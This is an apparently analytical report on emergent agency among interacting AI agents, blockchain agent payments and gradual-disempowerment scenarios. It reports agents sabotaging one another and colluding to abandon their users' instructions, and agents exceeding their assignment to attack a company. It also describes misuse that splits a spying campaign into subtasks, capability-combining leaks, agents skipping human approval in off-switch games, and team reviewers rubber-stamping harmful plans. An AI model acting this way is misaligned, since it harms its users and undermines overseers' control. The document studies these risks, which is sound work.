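The reform's designers wanted to keep profits earned by ordering transactions from concentrating power among those who add blocks, but power became concentrated among the builders instead. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no builder had more than 20% of the market in late 2022, but two builders together had 87.7% by September 2024. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that three builders produced about 80% of blocks between October 2023 and March 2024. By December 2025, builders supplied over 92.5% of all blocks, and the market was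 still highly concentrated, although a shared service had absorbed one of the two leaders.

One reason is that searchers prefer to send their most valuable trades to builders that often win, and builders need those trades to win. Zhang and colleagues identified 75 streams of transactions that went mainly to favoured builders and supplied about 71% of builders' revenue from trading. At first these streams rose and fell with the leaders' market shares, but later the leaders kept their shares without depending on them. The researchers conclude that concentration is "an emergent property" of the design, because large builders have lasting advantages and newcomers find it hard to start. That conclusion fits the data, but they also call the outcome inevitable, which the history of one blockchain cannot show.

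Ordinary users still pay for some of these profits. In a sandwich attack, a bot detects a user's large pending purchase, buys just before it and sells just after, so the user pays a higher price. ESMA judges that countermeasures have so far failed to solve such problems.

### Software with a wallet

Any program that holds the secret key to a blockchain wallet can spend the money in it. New payment standards are meant to make this routine for AI agents. With one of these standards, x402, an agent asks a website for data, and the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. A middleman called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.

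AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, is designed to let a shop check that a person authorised an agent's purchase. The person signs a digital mandate, for example to buy two concert tickets for at most £150, and the agent presents it when it pays. AP2 is also meant to work with bank cards. Card payments leave no public record, so outsiders can't count them as they can blockchain payments.

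But counting payments doesn't show how many are genuine. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on Base, a blockchain linked to Ethereum, from September 2025 to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of about 32 cents each, then traced where the money came from and went.

| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value |
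|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| Between wallets in a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a recipient outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves 27 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. In another case, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to one wallet, which sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had funded them. The exercise cost its operator less than $7,000.

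Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 that services in the main public catalogue received from payers with no visible link to them. If every payment they couldn't prove fictitious was genuine, the total would be $20.3 million. Genuine spending was therefore between about $670 and $72,000 a day. The range is wide partly because the ledger doesn't show what happened outside it, so a company holding money for thousands of real customers can look much like an operator paying itself.

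The payments also don't show whether the payer was an AI agent, a simple script or a person. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other signed transfer of this kind, so counting all such transfers gives only an upper limit on the number of x402 payments. Ling and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only transfers from known facilitators.

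Incentives plausibly explain the high count. Public indexes rank services by their number of payments, and facilitators cover the fees, so operators can raise their rank at almost no cost. When the largest facilitator started charging for each payment in January 2026, the count had its largest sustained fall, although some of the biggest groups of wallets stopped making payments at about the same time. From October to January, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581, while the average number of payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832. Someone who saw only the November and December totals could have mistaken this activity for a fast-growing machine economy.

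Promoters hope agents will do much more. Xu imagines agents that pay for computing power from their own earnings and so keep running without human help. Software can already make the payments, but there is little sign that agents earn the money to fund them. Of the 811 recipients named in the main catalogue, only 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Some blockchain organisations let software carry out collective decisions as well. Members vote with tokens, and a smart contract does whatever the majority approves, such as paying for a project from a shared fund. Unlike markets, these organisations can adopt a goal and act on it, so they are closer to being group agents in List and Pettit's sense. But anyone who can afford enough tokens can buy control. In April 2022, an attacker borrowed about $1 billion to gain a majority of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, approved a proposal to take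 its reserves, and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The project lost about $180 million.

People can sometimes overrule the code. In 2016, an attacker exploited a mistake in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and took roughly a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to change the ledger so that investors could get their money back.

A program with a wallet still needs a legal identity to sign a lease or sue a supplier. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that American company law could provide one. Somebody sets up a limited liability company as its only member, signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides, and then resigns. The program then controls a company that can still own property and make contracts. Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, argued in 2018 that programs could also come to control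 other kinds of company, and that states competing for company registrations have little incentive to prevent it.

The argument is largely untested in court, and critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would read the law this way. Many states also dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, though two companies might avoid this by owning each other. A program with money might not need this legal argument, because it could pay somebody to act as the director.

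### Do agents trade when nobody tells them to?

Most experiments with AI agents in markets assign them roles as buyers or sellers. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, asked whether exchange would arise among language-model agents that had no economic instructions. They put six agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek models, in a simulated world for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus a little for each call to its model, and dropped out when it had none left. Agents could gain more by solving computer-security puzzles, three of which became available each day. They could also send messages, vote and give one another energy. The researchers told them to survive but not how.

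In a world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages but never transferred energy. In 12 worlds with puzzles, they made 86 transfers, totaling about 14% of the energy that the puzzles produced. Of 34 transfers to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, 32 gave them enough to meet it and keep going. Agents also made 18 loans that borrowers repaid within a day. Two of the 12 worlds had no transfers.

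Zhang and Shang also tested whether a leader's power mattered. Agents in all 12 worlds elected a leader, but the leader decided who got the puzzles in only half of them. In the others, the computer assigned puzzles at random. Inequality in puzzles and energy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.085 higher when leaders had this power. Leaders gave themselves more of the puzzles, but there were fewer days when nobody received one, and the longest time any agent went without one was shorter. The result only just met the standard of evidence the researchers set in advance ($p = 0.025$), and it is based on six worlds of each kind.

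When running out of energy no longer had any consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four matched pairs of worlds. Agents still competed for the puzzles, contested elections and promised work to their supporters. Removing the instruction to survive had little effect on how often agents rescued each other. The transfers therefore seem to have depended more on the consequences of running out of energy than on the wording of the instructions.

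Zhang and Shang gave the agents an energy account, a way to make transfers and something scarce to compete for, and the models' training data presumably covered loans and elections, so we can't conclude that the agents invented an economy. The comparison without puzzles is also weak. It involved only one world, and all six agents dropped out because they reached a separate limit on model calls, not because they ran out of energy. They may have given each other nothing because none of them needed anything.

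None of the agents could make a binding promise. In one world, a candidate offered another agent a puzzle, with first choice of the type, in return for its vote. The candidate won, gave all three puzzles to others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". A smart contract that assigned the puzzle automatically after the election would have made the offer believable, but also made votes much easier to buy.

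## Groups of AI agents working on shared tasks

Companies increasingly give a single job, such as writing a program or drafting a business plan, to a team of language-model agents that divide the work. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "emergent agency" for goals or capabilities that appear when people combine systems that are harmless on their own. The paper said that such teams were still rare, and the first research direction it listed for emergent agency was to explore it in experiments.

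A group's capabilities and its goals need separate evidence. Four interpreters who each speak two languages may be able to pass a message from Finnish to Swahili, although none of them speaks both. Together they have a capability that no member has alone, but that doesn't give the group a goal of its own. A group with an emergent goal would keep adjusting its behaviour to reach a result that no member was trying to reach.

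### What a group can do that its members can't

Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own computer, and they shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. For comparison, Anthropic had other agents work alone, each searching a separate section of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models write), and the solo agents found 21 while producing 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many flaws per token. However, roughly half of the flaws it found were outside the sections the solo agents had been told to search. Within those sections, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable. The group's advantage therefore came largely from being free to choose where to look, and a single agent could be given the same freedom.

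Groups can also be worse than their members. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, less than the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

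### Two safe agents and an unsafe pair

Suppose a company wants to stop customer records from leaking. One of its agents can read the records but can't send anything outside the company. Another can email anyone but can't read the records. Each agent passes a safety check on its own, but if they can exchange messages, the pair can leak the records.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with a list of capabilities and a set of rules. Under each rule, whoever has certain capabilities also gains another one. To find out what an agent could do, one starts with the capabilities it has and applies the rules until they add nothing new. Here the only rule is that reading records and sending email together make a leak possible.

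| Checked | Starts with | Ends with |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | read | read |
| **Second agent** | send | send |
| **Both together** | read, send | read, send, leak |

The problem arises because the rule requires two capabilities at once. If every rule required only one, the pair could do only what one agent or the other could do alone.

Spera says that the example is deliberately minimal, and that security specialists have known for decades that people can combine permissions to gain access they shouldn't have. Of 900 recorded tasks from public tests of AI agents, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities together. That shows how common such steps are, but not how often they are dangerous. (Spera works for a software company, and a provisional patent covers the methods.)

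Safety can still be checked despite this example. In Spera's model, gaining a capability never removes another, so one check of everything the whole group can do also covers every smaller group within it. But a large group with varied tools will probably fail that check, and the company then has to decide which agents to keep apart. The company also needs to know the rules for what tools can do in combination, and nobody has a full list of those for a web browser, a payment account and a few hundred other tools.

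People can exploit this gap. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking tasks and gave these to other Claude agents. Those agents needn't have known what the tasks were for, but the hackers clearly did.

### Divided work and lost constraints

A team can also do harm because no member's job includes preventing it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethics. Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal and were based on cases brought by American federal agencies. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market share and profit margins. Countrywide Financial had done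 this through discriminatory lending, which led to a settlement of more than $300 million. In the teams, agents acting as managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced a joint proposal. The single agent received a list of the same roles and simulated their discussion before writing its own proposal.

The other two tasks involved programming. One was to recommend news articles from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

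With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another language model scored the proposals' ethics by how well they followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a scale from 1 to 7. Some single agents refused to write a proposal, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Crowdworkers who judged 74 proposals without knowing who had written them also preferred the single agents' work, giving it an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the teams'. Their scores reflect ordinary moral judgement rather than expert opinion.

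Shen and colleagues' main explanation is that dividing a task narrows what each agent considers. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those that only searched the web or projected profits did not. In the bank's case, one agent might choose the most profitable neighbourhoods, another the minimum income for a loan, and a third where to advertise. Each choice could look reasonable even if the whole plan, which a single agent would see, excluded most minority applicants.

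The teams also failed to correct themselves. When agents raised concerns by email, the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. The final proposal therefore came from agents that had not objected, in a process rather like Alchian's market selection. The agents that stopped writing may only have wanted replies that helped with their own part of the work. In the programming teams, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved whatever passed. One agent had written a fairly balanced way of ranking news, but still approved another agent's plan to recommend as much misinformation as possible.

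The client had asked for profit, so this was not an emergent goal. The team pursued it without a constraint that the same model usually applied when it worked alone.

With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, most of the difference between teams and single agents disappeared in two of the three settings. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below single agents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

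| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants' proposals | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news task, teams and single agents improved by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Shen and colleagues also found a large gap with Claude Sonnet 4 but no general gap with GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. The lack of a general gap is not especially reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own, and GPT-5-mini's teams had trouble sending emails in the right format. Team structure mattered less than the model. Across 90 teams of different sizes and layouts, ethics scores depended more on how many agents had been told to ignore ethics than on size or layout.

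### Coordination that shows only in the group

When a team does better than one agent, its members may have coordinated or may just have had more attempts. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers often credit such results to a whole greater than the sum of its parts, and describes a way to test that explanation. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied the test to a guessing game.

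Ten agents each choose a whole number, and the total has to equal a hidden target. They don't see one another's guesses or know how many agents are playing, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 103, they can't win by all choosing the same number, because the total would be a multiple of ten, so some agents have to respond differently from others.

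Riedl tests for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is equally likely to be up or down. Knowing the position of one switch gives 0 bits of information about whether the lamp is on, while knowing both gives 1 bit, which is enough to determine it.

In the game, one measure of synergy is

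$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1}).$$

Here $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess in that round, measured from an equal share of the target, and $I(A;B)$ is the information that $A$ gives about $B$. If $S$ is positive, the group's error this round gives more information about its next error than the separate guesses do when the information from each is added up. The measure can miss real coordination when the agents act alike, because each guess then gives the same information and the sum counts it ten times. Riedl therefore also measured synergy between pairs of agents and compared the results with shuffled versions of the data.

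He ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added a request to think about what the other agents might do. Groups given each set showed more synergy than the shuffled data. But only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from pooling the groups.

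The third set of instructions had the clearest effect. Agents took on more distinct roles, and their guesses predicted the group's next error, which they had not done under the other instructions. However, three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them. Riedl attributes this to the agents coordinating by responding to the same feedback, without forming more complicated relationships. The three sets of instructions led to similar success rates. Synergy was associated with success only in groups whose agents' guesses also contained overlapping information ($p = 0.014$).

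Riedl told the agents to reach the target, so the goal was not emergent, although some of the roles may have been. One could test for system-level agency by fixing one agent's guess halfway through a game and seeing whether the others made up the difference. Riedl warns that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated thought, and he tested only one game.

### Conventions that nobody chose

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli let language-model agents interact without central direction. The agents developed shared conventions, and the population became strongly biased towards some of them even when the individual agents were unbiased.

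A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 agents meet in random pairs, and each pair tries to use the same name for an object, either A or B. At first half of them use each name, so questioning them one by one would reveal no bias. When two agents disagree, the one that used B switches with probability 0.3, and the one that used A switches with probability 0.2. In the first round, about 25 of the 50 pairs disagree. On average 7.5 agents switch to A and 5 switch to B, so A gains 2.5 users. A keeps gaining users on average in later rounds, until eventually every agent uses it.

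The population's bias comes from how agents respond to disagreement, so asking agents for their first choice wouldn't reveal it. If someone later converts ten agents to B, disagreements tend to restore A as the convention. This meets the definition of system-level agency because each agent acts only to match its partner, not to preserve A.

The real experiment was also simple. Lee and colleagues point out that its agents were otherwise alike and had only two competing conventions. A population with several models and more conventions to choose from might settle on one less easily.

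### Copies that make the same choice

Agents built on the same model can act alike without influencing one another. In an early version of an Anthropic experiment where agents built a game, 18 of 30 independently named their first code branch "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also attributes the matching prices in its pricing game to the agents' shared model.

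Such similarity is harmless in a story title but can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests. An agent that asks more often than the others may get a larger share, but if all of them do it, the shares stay the same and the system has more requests to process. The overload is a side effect and not a strategy, like the shouting in a full restaurant, because it doesn't serve anyone's goal.

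Similarity between agents also makes them worse at checking each other's work. If two agents each miss one error in ten and their mistakes are independent, an error gets past both one time in a hundred. If the second agent is a copy that misses the same errors, one error in ten still gets past both. Anderson recommends always monitoring agents with a different model, ideally one from another model family.

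Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and many will use other companies' models. But it still expects agents in the same situation to behave more alike than people would.

### Agents that would each wait for permission

Supervisors generally want an AI agent to be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off. The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, gives one reason an agent might be willing. The agent isn't sure whether an action would help or harm, and it always receives the same payoff as its human supervisor. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the supervisor to decide. If the supervisor always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it prevents mistakes.

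If the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, a confident agent may prefer to act. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how confident it has to be. Suppose the agent's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\beta$ measures how error-prone the supervisor is. The agent is willing to wait exactly when

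$$|\mu| \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, it waits if the expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, acts if the value is above that range, and switches itself off if the value is below it.

Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager supervises both. Each agent expects that, if run alone, its own campaign would earn 0.48 and the other's would lose 0.48. If both run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%. The table shows what each agent expects, with the first agent's figure first.

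| | Second: launch | Second: wait | Second: off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First: launch** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **First: wait** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **First: off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. By this standard, each is corrigible individually. But the first agent does better by launching whether the second launches or waits, and if the first launches, the second does better by launching too. The only Nash equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking, although both would expect more if they both waited. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money.

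Agrawal and colleagues prove that this can't happen if the values of the two actions simply add up. In that case, any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together. But a small interaction between the actions can change this. An agent that expects 0.40 from its campaign would wait. If the two campaigns reinforce each other and add a further 0.15, the agent expects 0.55 from launching once the other has launched. This is above the limit, so it launches too.

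With values of 0.49 and 0.48, the example is close to the limit, but Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure for many other ways of combining two actions. They also assume that the agents choose at the same time, can't communicate and can override the manager. In practice, agents that could communicate might agree to wait.

An earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues shows how much could depend on such an agreement. In its example, two countries' AI systems detect the same cyberthreat. If both wait for approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are Nash equilibria. Each system should wait if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will, and should act otherwise.

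### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what agents do when their instructions conflict. It asked three copies of the same model to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. The agents didn't know about one another at first. They worked on the same machine for four hours, with enough control to undo each other's changes.

All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Each agent sabotaged the others deliberately to get its own version running, but none set out to start a conflict. Their instructions made a conflict likely, and each agent's defences then looked like an attack to the other two.

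Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model, and the outcomes differed between models. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually reached a settlement within two hours, and 98% of the episodes with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In these truces, agents typically apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. More capable models were not always less aggressive, since the Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce.

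In this experiment, one organisation controlled all three agents and could have corrected the instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that when agents from different organisations interact, a failure can arise between agents that no single organisation can control.

In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but Rust would probably win. The losing agents accepted the result and handed over the program, abandoning their users' instructions because of an agreement they had made among themselves.

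A similar case occurred on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents meant to work alone on a security test formed an organisation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. Many of the agents knew the aim of the attack and recognised that it was outside their assignment, so this was not a pure case of strategy without individual intention.

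## How unintended strategy could lead to catastrophe

Several authors have argued that humanity could lose control of its future, or even die out, without any person or program aiming at that. They tell the story in different ways, but most versions rely on something like these five steps:

1. Companies and governments that hand decisions to software outcompete those that don't.
2. Money, energy and other resources flow to whatever grows fastest.
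3. The fast-growing businesses come to supply one another, and need people less and less.
4. When somebody restrains one part of this system, other parts take over its work.
5. What people need then has little effect on what the system produces.

Delegation to software is easy to observe, and simple models show why resources flow to whatever grows. Reforms have sometimes moved a problem elsewhere in the same market instead of solving it, as on Ethereum. But nobody has observed software-run companies that meet all of one another's needs, and the claim that human needs would then stop mattering rests on historical analogy and conjecture.

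### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives the most detailed version. Rival technology companies sell assistants that study a business's cash flows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly, and it replaces many managers, including some chief executives. Businesses that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another, and robotic factories make almost anything they need. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

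At first this goes well for nearly everyone. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to bring a legal case against the companies under rules that judge harm by its effect on consumers. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors can no longer trace their transactions. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the software is serving people or only keeping them content. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the companies' well-defended facilities. The companies keep using up or destroying things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until humanity dies out.

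Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' activities. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. In the fastest version, a company releases free bargaining software to promote its digital currency. Programs built on the software make deals through smart contracts, and in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories.

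All the versions end the same way, and Critch calls what they share a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, writes as tkgilbert that roles and market structure explain such a process better than the choices of particular firms do. In these versions, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch compares it to a control loop because it keeps removing slower methods of production, including human ones, in whatever order they fall behind. That is close to system-level agency as this report defines it, though Critch prefers not to call these processes agents and adds that some of them are good.

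His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter who leads. But the group keeps going because its members share an intention to get dinner. Companies in the production web have no such shared intention, so competition alone would have to keep the web going.

The retellings also can't test whether the process is robust, because Critch wrote every ending. They show only that the ending doesn't depend on one particular order of events. Much of the research on such risks has this limitation. For example, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) identifies dangers in electricity grids and social welfare by constructing scenarios.

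### Three other versions

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A police force can reduce the number of reported burglaries by preventing burglaries or by making them tedious to report. Software that tries thousands of policies and keeps whichever lowers the number may well find a way to make reporting tedious before it finds a way to prevent burglaries. Christiano expects companies, governments and police forces to pursue such measures ever more effectively, while the measures drift away from what people wanted. People try to correct the measures, but eventually they need trial and error to find the corrections, which therefore also aim at something measurable. Human reasoning gradually loses its influence, and there may be no clear moment when everyone realises it.

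In a second, more violent scenario, Christiano supposes that some programs come to seek influence for its own sake. Training would not remove them, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would behave helpfully until a war or natural disaster left people unable to recover from a widespread failure of automation. The individual programs have dangerous goals here, so the scenario isn't really one of strategy without intention. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such programs.

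*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. The argument doesn't depend on programs having dangerous goals. A customer can buy coffee because thousands of strangers, most of them working for their own pay, grow, ship and brew it, and she has money to spend because somebody needs her work too. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to spread it. If AI could replace people in all these roles, people could still vote and buy things, but the less visible pressure to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content would weaken.

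Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute from relative disempowerment. In the absolute case, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In the relative case, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy does. Kulveit and colleagues consider even this an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who would happily give up influence for comfort might disagree, so part of the dispute over this argument is about values rather than predictions.

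Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that this level of ability may first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, and it is a claim about capability rather than catastrophe. Like the four interpreters who can pass on a message together, the group would have abilities that tests of its members could miss. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a way to govern economies of AI agents, acknowledges that its design monitors single agents and pairs but couldn't detect such a group forming in the wider network.

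If the hypothesis is right, the other scenarios could begin before any single system looked dangerous. But it is still a hypothesis, and Anthropic's bug-hunting agents did no better working together than working alone on the same code.

### What competition rewards

Companies already let software set prices and trade shares, but this doesn't always give them an advantage over their rivals. In the German petrol study, a station's margins didn't rise if it adopted pricing software and its neighbour didn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, because AI workers can be copied quickly and employers don't owe them a minimum wage. They also expect people to stop training for jobs that software might soon do, which would leave employers with fewer people to hire and more reason to automate.

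The historical record doesn't yet show people becoming less important to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received about 60% of American national output for over a century, through many waves of automation, but they argue that AI is different because it could replace human thinking in general, including in whatever new jobs appear. This forecast is hard to test. In the simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't count against the forecast.

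Competition can also push firms that use software to give up control of it. Suppose a board reviews its software's main decisions every Friday, and a rival that skips such reviews keeps winning contracts because it can answer at once. The board moves to monthly reviews, then yearly ones. Every board might prefer that they all kept weekly reviews, but each does better by reviewing less often, as in the two sellers' game. The strength of this pressure depends on how many contracts a firm would lose by answering a few days later.

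The same question of size arises for growth. Suppose two equally large groups of companies both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends part of its earnings on people's welfare.

| Share of earnings spent on people | Years until the other group is twice as large |
|---|---|
| 5% | 152 |
| 20% | 38 |
| 50% | 15 |

In the first row, the generous companies would by then be nearly a million times their original size, so 5% of their earnings would be an enormous sum. Such competition would push people aside quickly only if looking after them were expensive. But the calculation assumes that nobody seizes the generous companies' property and that both groups have equally good investments. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning most of the old economy may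 not help much if the growth is elsewhere.

### Buyers, owners and missing parts

If the companies stopped serving people, customers could stop buying from them and owners could take their money out. This is how people usually deal with a bad business, and it works as long as the business needs their money.

In the production web, many companies sell mainly to other companies. A mine sells ore to a steelworks, the steelworks sells steel to a robot factory, and the factory sells robots to the mine. A consumer boycott would hardly affect them. Owners who sell their shares only transfer them to someone else. To take money out of the company, they would have to order it to pay out its profits or close. Christiano expects owners eventually to be surrounded by advisers who mislead them about how their money is used, but then the danger comes from dishonest advisers as well as from competition.

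A network that can operate without people would be hard to build. If it made 99% of what it needed but bought one kind of bearing from a factory run by people, that factory could stop it by withholding the bearings. But people might also rely on the network for food and electricity, so they could use the bearings as a threat only if they could go without those supplies for longer than the network could go without bearings.

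The agent economies that exist today are far from this. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies such economies by whether somebody designed them and how freely they exchange goods and money with the human economy. It notes that an unplanned economy with free exchange would in practice just be AI agents taking part in the human economy. Most of the x402 payments traced so far only moved money between linked wallets. A self-sufficient network would need mines, power stations and factories that could repair themselves, and it remains a conjecture.

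### Can governments restrain it?

Governments could tax automated companies and give everyone an income. This would interrupt a pathway described in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford to survive. Kulveit and colleagues object that the payments would also make people dependent on the state. A government funded by AI companies does not have to keep its citizens productive and cooperative, as one funded by their taxes does, and it can threaten to stop the payments.

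The evidence comes from states that live largely on income such as oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond to them less. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the 1960s, and it has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it, which is a reason to set them up early.

States have also restrained powerful businesses before. The United States broke up Standard Oil in 1911 and AT&T in 1984, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit profitable chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this history. In his view, they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people would interpret what was happening and organise. They might act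 on an expectation alone, as depositors do when they empty a sound bank because of a rumour.

This is a strong objection to treating the outcome as inevitable, but it is less reassuring about how things would go, because Jedlička expects the opposition to cause major conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives. He also overstates his case against Kulveit and colleagues, who do discuss how governments, markets and culture might correct one another, and argue that these checks can fail. One of their examples is the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence laws and attitudes. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned smoking indoors, so the example shows that an industry can delay regulation for a long time. Such a delay would matter most if automation moved quickly.

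Competition between countries makes restraint harder. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit et al. all expect countries that slow down alone to fall behind. But an agreement would probably need only a few governments, since a handful of countries have most of the world's military and economic power. Their leaders would also die in the worst case, which gives them a stronger motive to cooperate than they have on climate change. They have so far avoided nuclear war for much the same reason.

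But leaders have to see the danger in time. Christiano points out that people really would be getting richer for a while, and that the early signs would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. He also suggests that if people fixed every small failure promptly, they might never experience a medium-sized failure that would alarm them into acting.

### A system without a fixed goal

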